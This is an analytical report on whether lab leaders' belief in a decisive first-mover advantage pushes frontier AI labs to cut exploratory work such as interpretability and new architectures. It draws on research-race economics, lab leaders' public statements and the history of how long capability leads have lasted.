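# How Belief in Decisive Advantage Affects AI Labs' Funding of Exploratory Research

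## The question and the ideas it rests on

Frontier labs are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current capability. Their main input is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. A lab with chips free for the next three months can use them to train a larger version of a model whose design it already knows works, or to try a method that nobody has yet made work at scale and that may yield nothing.

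Some people who run or fund these labs expect the first lab to reach a certain level of capability to gain a lead that no rival can close. This belief seems to favor building a larger model over exploratory research. If only the winner benefits, a lab could lose everything by spending three months on a failed idea, and research that takes five years to produce results would come too late. On this reasoning, the belief leads labs to underfund slow or uncertain work, such as attempts to understand how models function or to find new ways of building them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar argument about safety. It describes a contest in which the first to reach key capabilities takes most of the reward, adds that AI is advancing at unprecedented speed, and concludes that labs have too little time for careful work that might take years to produce results. Competition and fast progress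 are separate causes, though, since fast progress would shorten the time available even to a lab that had no rivals.

Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI in January 2026 illustrates this choice. Tworek had led work on the company's reasoning models and wanted to pursue riskier research, but OpenAI repeatedly turned down his requests for more resources, according to The American Bazaar, which draws on reporting by the Financial Times. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the company was moving resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. These events fit the argument, but the reasons Tworek gives in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* don't require anyone at OpenAI to believe in a lasting lead. He cites fierce competition for the best model, the need to keep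 users and justify the cost of chips, organisation charts that obstruct work across teams, and salaries so high that researchers avoid risking their jobs.

### Decisive advantage and winner-take-all

The strongest version of the belief comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, apply the concept to companies as well as states, so that whoever controls sufficiently powerful AI could use it to take control over others, for instance by military force. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a doctrine in which the leader can keep its lead indefinitely or even widen it.

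Such an advantage requires a large gap in capability, and the size of the gap depends on how fast the leader is improving. Katja Grace (2014) writes in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, that leading technology projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. At ordinary rates of progress, a lead of a few months is a small gap in capability. Bostrom's argument depends on a takeoff, a period in which AI improves at an accelerating pace. A project that starts the takeoff slightly behind may still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability.

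Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replies in a contribution to the same summary that new technologies usually diffuse. A small group with a technical edge still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and it usually sells or leases what it has. Christiano estimates that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A team with a hundred billion would need roughly a hundredfold gain, so the objection is weaker for a very large company than for a small laboratory. Those who believe in decisive advantage still have to explain why AI should differ from other technologies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner of a race could dominate the losers.

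A lab's leaders can hold a weaker, commercial version of the belief that doesn't involve world domination. The first company to develop a technology may keep it secret or patent it, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and talent before others do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list these benefits but warn that late entrants also have advantages, such as using the front-runner's research without having to fund it. They add that AI development may have no end point and companies might compete perpetually to stay ahead, in which case leading one year would not guarantee leading the next.

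Both the military and commercial versions involve a lead large enough that rivals can no longer catch up or compete for the main gains. "Decisive advantage" here means such a lead.

Economists who study research often assume that it is a winner-take-all contest, in which the first to succeed receives nearly all the reward. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, call this assumption an idealisation. Patents come close to making it true, and even without them the first firm to develop a product often earns a large share of the profits. Inferior inventions earn disproportionately little, but more than nothing, so the winner's advantage is better treated as a matter of degree. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of competition between countries, lets this advantage range from 0, where winning brings no special benefit, to 1, where the winner takes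 all. For a lab, the corresponding quantity is the prize gap, the difference between what first place and second place are worth to it. A lab that believes in decisive advantage believes that this gap is large.

How much a month is worth depends on both the prize gap and contest sensitivity, which is how much each month of head start raises a lab's odds of winning the prize. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing labs and sets the sensitivity at the value that leads each of them to put half its compute into research on stronger models. At that value, a lab one month ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 35 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if it has no lead. A one-year lead raises its chance to about 55 percent. At higher sensitivity, smaller leads are enough to decide the contest, until in the limit a lead of a single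 day is enough and the contest is purely winner-take-all. So a lab can believe that the prize is enormous and still see little reason to hurry, if gaining or losing a month would hardly change its chances.

### Exploration and exploitation

A lab that hurries sacrifices what researchers who study organisations call exploration. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) contrasted exploration, the search for new possibilities, with exploitation, the use and refinement of what an organisation already knows. Exploration includes experimentation, play and risk taking, while exploitation includes efficiency, production and execution. Training a bigger model of a proven design is exploitation, even if it costs billions. Exploratory research has uncertain results, and its benefits, if any, come late. Both activities draw on the same scarce resources. An organisation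 that only explores accumulates undeveloped ideas, and one that only exploits can get stuck with an inferior method that it has become very good at using.

March's explanation of why organisations favour exploitation does not depend on competition. Returns from exploration are less certain, arrive later and occur further from the people who did the work. Exploitation gives quick, clear feedback, and each success builds competence that makes the same method more attractive next time. One of March's simulations includes no competitors. In it, 50 individuals hold beliefs about 30 features of the world and learn from a shared organisational code, while the code learns from individuals whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. If the individuals adopt the code quickly, they all agree early, and the organisation ends up knowing less than it would have with slower learners, because the code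 can improve only through people whose beliefs still differ from it. A lab that neglects exploration may therefore be doing what organisations commonly do, and belief in decisive advantage can explain only the neglect beyond that.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, consists of a vast set of numbers that training adjusts automatically. Programmers don't write the rules it uses to reach an answer, and its decisions are notoriously hard to explain, as Askell and colleagues note. Researchers record which parts of the network become active as it works, look for patterns that correspond to concepts or steps in a calculation, and then alter those patterns to see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. A good explanation could help a developer find faults that tests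 of the output alone would miss. Nobody can promise when researchers will be able to explain a whole frontier model, or how complete the explanation will be.

A new paradigm is an architecture or training method that departs from scaling up today's large language models. These models learn largely by predicting the next piece of text in enormous collections of writing, and most use the transformer, a network design from 2017. The Decoder reports Tworek as saying that the industry committed to transformers six years ago and has been scaling them since, and that the major labs are all optimising the same technology. He names two alternatives, an entirely new architecture and continuous learning, in which a model would keep learning while in use. Current models learn in a separate phase beforehand.

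Gan divides a lab's compute among serving customers, capability research (which trains stronger models) and safety research. Work on new paradigms, such as a new architecture, falls under capability research, which a racing lab has the most reason to expand. Interpretability falls mostly under safety research. A lab could also spend more on capability research overall while cutting the exploratory part, so total research spending is a poor measure of exploration.

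To compare quick and slow projects, economists use a discovery rate, also known as a hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that a project succeeds, given that it has not succeeded yet. Suppose that a quick project has a discovery rate of 5 percent a month and a slow one a rate of 1 percent. The quick project has a 45 percent chance of success within a year and takes 20 months on average. For the slow project the chance within a year is 11 percent and the average wait is 100 months. Labs also discount, which means that they value a reward less the later it comes. If λ is the discovery rate and r the discount rate, a reward R that arrives on success has an expected value today, running costs aside, of

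R × λ / (λ + r).

Gan assumes a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, or about 3 percent a year. At that rate, a reward of 100 is worth about 95 today if it depends on the quick project and about 80 if it depends on the slow one. The slow project's reward would need to be only about a fifth larger to be worth as much today. Discounting alone is therefore a rather weak reason to avoid slow research. A lab that avoids it probably has other reasons, such as the running costs or the fear that a rival will take the reward first.

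### Four properties of exploratory research

Research may be called "exploratory" for at least four reasons: it is slow, its outcome is uncertain, it differs from what rivals are doing, or its results could easily benefit rivals. A project can have some of these properties without the others, but they are easy to conflate because work on interpretability and new architectures often has several at once.

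Building a data centre for a larger training run can take years, but the engineers know roughly what they will get, rivals are building the same thing, and the finished building doesn't help those rivals. An unusual change to the training procedure, tested on a small model, will probably fail, but the lab will know within days. A lab that adapts a proven method to the records of an industry its competitors ignore is doing something different from them, with little risk or delay. A routine repair to software that all the labs share is quick, safe and unoriginal, but it helps every rival as soon as the lab releases it.

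That last kind of benefit is a spillover, the part of the gain from a firm's research that goes to others, including rivals. Any number of people can use an algorithm without using it up. Copying still takes time and effort, so the originator of an idea may have an effective monopoly for a while even after publishing it, as Bostrom noted in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). But secrecy does not always protect a discovery. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor according to which, by the end of 1947, perhaps twenty-five organisations could have made one just from knowing it was possible. A lab that releases a product based on a new paradigm shows its rivals at least that such a product is possible.

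In a race, the four properties may affect a lab's willingness to fund a project in different directions. Slowness counts against a project if a month's lead improves the odds of winning. Uncertainty can count in its favor. When only the best result earns anything, a mediocre success is worth no more than a failure, and March's model of competition for first place shows that variability can then make up for a lower average. Spillovers count against a project more as the prize gap grows, because they help the rivals a lab needs to beat, although the lab can often keep the work secret instead of dropping it.

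Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that competing firms choose projects that are too similar, too quick and too risky compared with the set that would serve society best. It does not matter to society which firm solves the problem, but each firm wants to be the one that does. A firm that turns to quicker work to be first therefore ignores the loss it imposes on others, which is a racing externality. It does not directly follow that a lab will move further in the same three directions if it comes to believe the prize is larger.

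Still, the four properties already suggest that the simple argument is too broad. A race discourages labs from funding interpretability work that takes years and that they publish for everyone to use, since both the delay and the sharing count against it. But a race might even encourage labs to fund a new architecture that they can test in months and keep to themselves.

### From belief to budget

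Belief in decisive advantage reduces exploratory research only if several conditions hold. The people who control a lab must believe that the prize gap is large. That belief must give them an incentive to finish sooner, the incentive must change which projects they choose, and the change must be big enough to appear in the observed budget of chips, staff and money. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal treatment of the first steps, models several teams racing to build the first AI. It assumes that the first AI will be very powerful, which gives each team an incentive to skimp on safety if that helps it finish first.

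Belief in a decisive advantage need not create urgency, though, because much depends on how close the rivals are. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test after the rest of an AI system is ready. In a tight race, a team that does this work may lose the lead to a less careful developer. A team with a long lead can take the six months, however highly it values winning. Urgency also need not reduce exploration. In Gan's model, safety effort is fixed by assumption, so a lab that speeds up diverts compute from serving customers.

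It is also hard to infer leaders' beliefs from a lab's budget. A lab may cut exploratory work because its leaders expect the winner to take everything, because investors want revenue this year, or because of the organisational habits that March described. The cut would look the same in the accounts in all three cases.

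## What AI labs believe about winning, and whether leads last

Leaders of AI labs have discussed their beliefs about winning in charters, interviews, material for investors and, since October 2026, a securities filing. These statements are useful because budgets alone cannot show what leaders believe. Few leaders have claimed outright that the first lab to reach some level of capability will stay ahead permanently. Some expect AI that improves AI to make a lead grow, some expect scale and customers to secure a lab's market position, and others expect several labs to stay roughly level. These beliefs can coexist, since a leader might expect near parity for years and then a runaway lead once AI does most of the research.

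### What the leaders have said

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the late stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The promise suggests that OpenAI expected the final stage before AGI to differ from ordinary product competition, but it does not show that OpenAI expected the winner to keep its lead.

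OpenAI cited the Charter's clause on stepping aside again in 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Three years later, its chief executive replaced the Charter's language. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) contrasts a future in which a small group holds power with one in which many people share it. A comparison republished by index.vn calls the new position on competition a 180-degree shift, because the principles no longer mention stepping aside. The omission is weak evidence for such a shift, since OpenAI may want to win more than it did in 2018, or it may have stopped expecting to meet a rival it would trust.

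Among AI labs, Anthropic has come closest to stating a belief in decisive advantage. In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained a pitch deck that Anthropic had prepared for investors. According to Slashdot's summary of the report, *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, Anthropic wanted as much as $5 billion over two years and planned a model ten times more capable than the best of the day. It told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Since it wrote "companies" in the plural, Anthropic may have meant that a small group would pull away from everyone else while its members stayed close to one another.

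In a January 2025 essay on export controls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a temporary lead in AI might become durable because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems. He was discussing competition between the United States and China, not between companies.

The idea appears in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement in which AI designs its own successors, as the core of the business plan. On this reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop. A lab with no hope of dominating can still hold this belief if it fears that a rival's lead will grow.

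Politicians are blunter. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and an August 2026 essay in which Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg stresses the need to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. A country could beat its rivals while its own labs stayed level with one another, so such statements are poor evidence of what a lab expects to gain by beating domestic competitors.

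Belief in the power of scale dates back to at least 2018. In December of that year Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, emailed its leaders that it had no chance of mattering beside Google and its lab DeepMind without a dramatic change in execution and resources, and that it needed billions of dollars a year. OpenAI later raised billions, so his forecast was never tested. Amodei has put more weight on customers. In a December 2025 interview recalled by Fortune (2026), he said he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre, because on an income statement revenue adds to profit and a data centre subtracts from it.

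Labs may also need to win customers to survive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes an "existential race to capture market share" among frontier labs, which gives them a reason to invest unevenly in research. If second place means bankruptcy, the prize gap between first and second place is large even if first place changes hands every year. A lab's leaders could therefore act as though the winner takes everything without believing that any lead will last.

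Other statements suggest that labs are roughly even. In July 2024 Zuckerberg defended giving away Meta's models, partly by arguing that the field was so competitive that releasing any one model would not surrender a great advantage. In January 2025, after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model, Altman said on Reddit that OpenAI would make better models but have less of a lead than in earlier years. A year later Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said Chinese models might be only months behind.

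*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have said they are content for others to lead at the frontier. Both companies have the money to race, so their attitude may reflect disbelief in decisive advantage. But Siegler also notes that each still has teams trying to build frontier models, and that each has invested heavily in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Having a stake in both leading labs gives the two companies less reason to worry about which lab wins.

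### How a lead could feed itself

Rendall and colleagues describe cycles in which AI systems help with AI research, producing systems that are even better at creating the next generation. Within a single lab, the cycle would begin with a model that can do a useful share of the researchers' work, such as writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. The lab uses this model internally before any rival has one as good. Research speeds up, and the next model arrives sooner. That model does more of the work, and does it better, while a rival one generation behind still relies on a weaker model.

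As in Bostrom's takeoff, this process can widen a gap in capability without widening the gap in time. Suppose a follower travels exactly the same path as the leader, six months later, and that capability on some scale doubles every year. The leader is then always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If AI assistance cuts the doubling time to two months for both labs, the same six months make the leader eight times as capable. For a lead of τ months and a doubling time of d months, the ratio between them is

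2^(τ/d).

If d keeps shrinking, the ratio keeps rising, even though the follower never falls further behind in calendar time. Better AI makes the next improvement easier to find, but the easy improvements run out, so whether d keeps shrinking depends on which effect is stronger. A ratio of eight on an arbitrary scale does not by itself show that the leader has a decisive advantage, because Christiano's objection about the rest of the world's combined research still applies.

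For a lead measured in months to lengthen, the leader needs something the follower cannot get as easily, and money is a plausible candidate. A better model attracts customers, their payments buy chips, and the chips train a better model. Anthropic's finances show how quickly this cycle can begin to pay for itself. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), an account of the S-1, Anthropic spent more than ten dollars on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in 2023, but only 48 cents in the first half of 2026. Investors can speed up the cycle by paying for chips before the revenue exists. Rendall and colleagues add slower cycles in which AI improves chip design and manufacturing capacity.

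### What could stop it

Chips limit the cycle as well as feeding it. A thousand automated researchers who share one cluster still have to wait for their experiments to finish. If experiments and training runs take up half of a project's time, AI that makes everything else instantaneous only doubles the project's speed. The leader may also depend on its competitors for compute. Huxiu lists agreements under which Anthropic will buy about $114.5 billion of compute from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $44.9 billion from Microsoft. Google builds its own frontier models, and it profits from Anthropic's growth while supplying the compute that Anthropic would need to pull ahead of it. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that, outside the lab, even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything.

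Knowledge also spreads between labs. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, and anyone who changes employers takes with them a sense of which methods work and, often more usefully, which ones failed. Rivals can also learn from publications, products and theft. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers set during training, gets the whole model at once, but not the chips needed to run millions of copies.

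Distillation lets a rival learn from a model without stealing it. The rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. This costs less than the original work because the new model learns from finished solutions that the original may have needed vast numbers of failed attempts to find. DeepSeek demonstrated distillation with its own models in January 2025, when it trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its large reasoning model, R1. One of them did better on reasoning tests than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by trial and error.

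A follower that relies on distillation will find it hard to take the lead, because its model learns mainly what the leader's model can already do. The follower also needs access to that model, which the leader can limit by hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, blocking suspicious accounts or not releasing the model. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had allowed only a select group of users to try its Mythos model. Anthropic said it wanted to keep hackers from misusing the model, but restricting access also protects against distillation. These restrictions reduce sales, so a lab that needs revenue to buy chips cannot withhold everything.

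### How long leads have lasted

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1's results on mathematics and coding tests, and published the weights for anyone to download. By that measure, the lead lasted about four months. But OpenAI had announced a stronger successor, o3, in December, so DeepSeek had matched a model that OpenAI was already replacing. Amodei's January 2025 essay suggested a somewhat wider gap, describing an earlier DeepSeek model as close to American models seven to ten months older. Amodei was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports at the time, which could have biased his estimate in either direction, since a small gap makes the threat urgent and a large one suggests that controls work.

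The American labs have also overtaken one another. Google developed the technology underlying today's language models, which Siegler says should have given it a head start of years, but competitors surprised it. Google recovered and seemed to some observers to be pulling away, but by August 2026 it had fallen behind again. Siegler suggests internal politics and a lack of focus as possible reasons. If that is right, a lab can lose a lead through poor management even when it has the ideas, money and chips.

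Anthropic's position changed even faster, and its clear lead lasted a few months at most. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) describes a company once seen as the underdog, which investors valued above OpenAI for the first time in late May 2026, at $965 billion. Its valuation in February had been $380 billion. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic in "pole position" at the start of June, but warned that the lead could be fleeting, particularly because Google planned to raise $80 billion to expand. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others over the following quarter, and for a time its models became less useful in practice. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which impressed users.

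Revenue has been similarly volatile, though there is also some evidence for lock-in. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current monthly rate multiplied by twelve) rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July, according to Big Technology. OpenAI was far larger at the time and expected to reach $20 billion annualised by the end of the year, The Decoder reported. In December 2025 Amodei thought that Anthropic passing OpenAI in revenue within a year was perhaps the most likely outcome. By early June 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had reportedly crossed $47 billion, more than twice what OpenAI had expected for the end of 2025. Anthropic had grown tenfold in under a year despite OpenAI's larger customer base.

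On the other hand, Anthropic's existing customers stayed and spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, according to Huxiu, which puts its net revenue retention at about 900 percent. This may not show lock-in, because demand was soaring at the time and Anthropic's models were among the best. About 83 percent of its 2025 revenue came from usage charges, which customers can reduce quickly. The third quarter of 2026 was a mild test of whether customers would stay. Despite stronger competition, revenue grew by about 45 percent over the previous quarter, though this was much slower than before. Customers seem likely to stay with a lab through one weak quarter, but nobody has yet seen whether they would stay through two years of inferior models.

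Release dates are also a flawed measure of a lab's lead, because labs do not release everything they have. Siegler reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI held models back in 2026. Axios reports that in September OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than Astra, had solved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. The time between two public releases therefore measures the gap between products, and the gap between the labs' best internal models could be larger or smaller. The internal models are the ones that would drive a self-reinforcing lead.

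### Why automated research could be different

These leads arose while people still directed the research at every lab, and rivals caught up through channels that largely depend on people and products. A lab that automated most of its research could restrict several of those channels at once. Fewer employees would understand the newest methods, so a departing employee would take less knowledge to a rival. The lab could keep its best research model off the market so that rivals could not distil it. Each month of delay would also leave a follower further behind in capability. Theft would still be possible and would become more tempting, because the thief would gain the model's ability to do research.

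Events in 2026 offer a partial test of whether automating research secures a lead. In June, according to SmarterX, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its own software, yet Anthropic lost ground in the following months. Automating most of the coding was evidently not enough to secure a lead. This is weaker evidence about automating all of research, including choosing experiments and interpreting their results. OpenAI was also automating, and announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". If two close rivals automate at the same pace, they can keep trading first place while both leave everyone else behind, much as Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck implied.

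Forecasts of rapid progress also don't establish whether a lead would last. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. That figure is about global progress, not the gaps between labs. If every lab speeds up tenfold, a lead of a few months becomes more valuable, but the labs behind also have far more capable tools to respond with. Comparing the labs' internal models over time would give better evidence of whether the gaps grow as automation advances, but outsiders cannot do this.

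### How far to trust the statements

AI lab leaders often talk about winning when they want something from the listener. The 2023 pitch deck was private, which makes it more revealing than a press release, but Anthropic wrote it to raise money. Investors who hear that the companies leading in 2025 and 2026 will be impossible to catch have a strong reason to invest immediately, so the claim would have been useful to Anthropic whether or not its founders believed it. Musk's email has a similar weakness as evidence, because he was pressing OpenAI's leaders to change course.

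Investors could have valued Anthropic as highly as they did without expecting it to gain a decisive advantage. *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026) argues that the offering makes sense only to someone who thinks Anthropic is about to win a race to a superintelligence that will take over the world. But the valuation of $965 billion was about twenty times Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time, and investors have paid multiples that high for fast-growing software companies without expecting them to dominate the world. Investors went on to pay $83 a share in November, above the range Anthropic had proposed, in what *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) calls the largest initial public offering in history. They may have expected a lasting lead, or just a very large market with room for several labs.

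Shareholders can sue a company that conceals a serious risk, so its lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of in a securities filing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's filing gave about 94 pages to threats to its business. It told investors that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries, and that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". The statement about research is better evidence than the warning about power and wealth, which has no probability attached, because it describes what the company is already doing and a false description could lead to a lawsuit. Mowshowitz suspects the opposite bias, that Anthropic is playing down the dangers of AI to sound like a normal company.

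Lobbying and recruitment also make it harder to infer what labs believe from what they say. OpenAI (2026) opened its June 2026 public policy agenda with a promise to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few". The promise may be sincere, but a company that expected to hold that power would also have good reason to make it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator whom Axios quotes, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken proposals for mandatory outside audits. Labs also compete for researchers, many of whom worry about a race. A pledge like the one in OpenAI's Charter could help a lab hire them, and would require no action unless a rival met its conditions.

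Statements deserve more weight when the speaker has something to lose by making them. Altman gained little with investors by admitting that OpenAI's lead would shrink. Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His departure is good evidence that at least one insider took the prospect seriously, but not that the labs' leaders expect to keep what they win. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also took it seriously but drew a different lesson, writing the same month that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. Even a leader who is certain that the winner will take everything may therefore decide to slow down. None of these people quantified contest sensitivity, so their statements give little idea of how much they would sacrifice to gain a month.

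## How a larger prize for first place changes the pace of research

Since the 1970s, economists have studied how much faster firms work when finishing first is worth more than finishing second. Applying their models to AI labs requires numbers that no lab leader has supplied, such as how much the runner-up keeps and how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning. But the models separate the effect of a large prize gap from other reasons to hurry, some of which would apply even to a lab that expected no lasting lead.

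### The basic race

The classic versions are by Loury (1979) and by Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980). In both, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Racing to Ruin*, a firm makes a single investment choice. The investment buys a discovery rate h. Let H be the rivals' combined discovery rate, r the discount rate, W the value of coming first and L the value of coming second, so that W − L is the prize gap. Leaving costs aside, the race is worth

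(hW + HL) / (r + h + H)

to the lab today. With no rivals, H is zero and the expression reduces to the value of a single discounted project. The gain from a slightly higher discovery rate is the derivative with respect to h:

[rW + H(W − L)] / (r + h + H)².

The term rW is the benefit of collecting the reward sooner, which a lab would get even without rivals. The term H(W − L) is the benefit of succeeding before a rival does. It grows with the prize gap and the rivals' speed, and it is zero if second place is worth as much as first. The denominator reflects diminishing returns, because a little extra speed saves little time if somebody is likely to succeed soon anyway.

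Suppose three equal labs each have a discovery rate of 5 percent a month, the discount rate is 0.25 percent a month, and first place is worth 100. If second place is worth nothing, raising its discovery rate by one percentage point is worth about 4.4 to a lab. The same improvement is worth about 1 if second place is worth 80, and about 0.1 if second place is worth 100. Impatience alone therefore gives these labs hardly any reason to hurry, and when second place is worth nothing, more than 97 percent of the incentive comes from the gap between the prizes.

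Belief in decisive advantage can widen the gap between first and second place by leading a lab's leader to expect that the winner will gain more or that the loser will keep less. At these discovery rates, the two changes add almost equally to the incentive to hurry, but the first raises the race's value to the lab and the second lowers it. A lab that hopes to dominate and a lab that fears bankruptcy in second place may therefore hurry equally, even though they feel very differently about the race.

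The effect of adding rivals depends on when labs pay for research. If they pay up front and the loser gets nothing, faster rivals raise a lab's incentive to invest only while the rivals' combined discovery rate plus the discount rate is below the lab's own discovery rate. Beyond that point, faster rivals mostly shorten the time in which the lab's investment could pay off. In Lee and Wilde's (1980) model, labs instead keep spending until one succeeds, and faster rivals make each lab work harder because an earlier finish also means paying for the extra effort for less time. AI labs face both kinds of cost, since they sign contracts for data centres years ahead but pay for staff and electricity as they go.

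In this race, a lab's chance of winning is h/(h + H), and this formula already determines contest sensitivity. If a lab expects to need 20 months, each month it cuts from that wait multiplies its odds of winning by only about 1.05, and the effect is even smaller in longer projects.

### What a month is worth to a lab

Gan treats contest sensitivity as a separate parameter and adds a danger that all the labs share. The race covers a takeoff period, from when AI automates machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, which would wipe out the value of all three labs regardless of which one caused it. Slower research gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability. It also keeps dangerous AI systems in use for longer, but under the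 model's main assumptions, the benefit of the extra learning outweighs this added risk.

Every surviving lab keeps a business of equal value, and the winner also receives a prize worth three times that. First place is therefore worth four times as much as second, a large gap but well short of winner-take-all.

Gan uses a sensitivity of 0.075 a month, at which arriving one month earlier raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is one and a half times what each lab expects to be worth before the winner is known, so the better odds add 2.5 percent to the lab's value. Getting everything a month sooner adds another 0.25 percent through discounting. A month is worth 2.75 percent to the lab in total, so the lab will accept a month's delay only for an equally large reduction in danger.

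But a lab that slows down alone reduces only the danger from its own models, a third of the total. For it to accept the delay, a month would have to remove three times as much danger if all the labs took it: about 8.3 percent, measured as a reduction in the cumulative hazard (the monthly chances of catastrophe added up over the whole period). At full speed, a reduction of that size would bring the probability of catastrophe down from 75 to about 73 percent. Gan calls this threshold a hurdle, and for N labs it equals

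Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ is the contest sensitivity and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, here one half. Of the 8.3 percent, discounting accounts for 0.25, the labs' neglect of the danger they impose on one another for 0.5, and the contest for 7.5.

Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, the hurdle is only 0.25 percent. All the labs slow together, so nobody's odds change, and the rule takes the whole reduction in danger into account. The difference between the two hurdles has large effects on how much compute the labs devote to capability research and how long the takeoff lasts:

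| Scenario in Gan's model | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Sensitivity halved | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Sensitivity doubled | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

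In the model, halving the share of compute spent on research from 50 to 25 percent delays arrival by only about four months. The delay is short because a lab is assumed to need four times the research compute to double its pace, and the stock of chips is assumed to double every six months, so a lab that holds back now has much more compute later.

Lowering the sensitivity also changes the pace more than raising it does. Doubling it makes labs put the maximum into capability research, everything except the 5 percent reserved for safety, but shortens the takeoff by less than four months. Halving it lengthens the takeoff by more than eleven months. If labs already race as hard as Gan assumes, a stronger belief in decisive advantage would speed them up only modestly, while a weaker belief would slow them down a lot.

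Changing the prize gives nearly the same results as changing the sensitivity, because the two enter the hurdle only as a product. When Gan cuts the prize so that first place is worth twice as much as second, research falls to about 8 percent of compute and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. When first place is worth ten times as much, labs reach the 95 percent ceiling. An observer therefore could not tell from a lab's pace whether its leader had become convinced that the prize is larger or that small leads decide the contest.

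The pace of research also depends on how many labs are racing. If the prize, the sensitivity and the total danger at a given pace stay the same, two labs would put 11 percent of compute into research, three would put in 50 percent, and four would reach the ceiling. A new competitor can therefore lead a lab's leaders to hurry more even if their view of the prize hasn't changed.

### Common rules, pledges and publication

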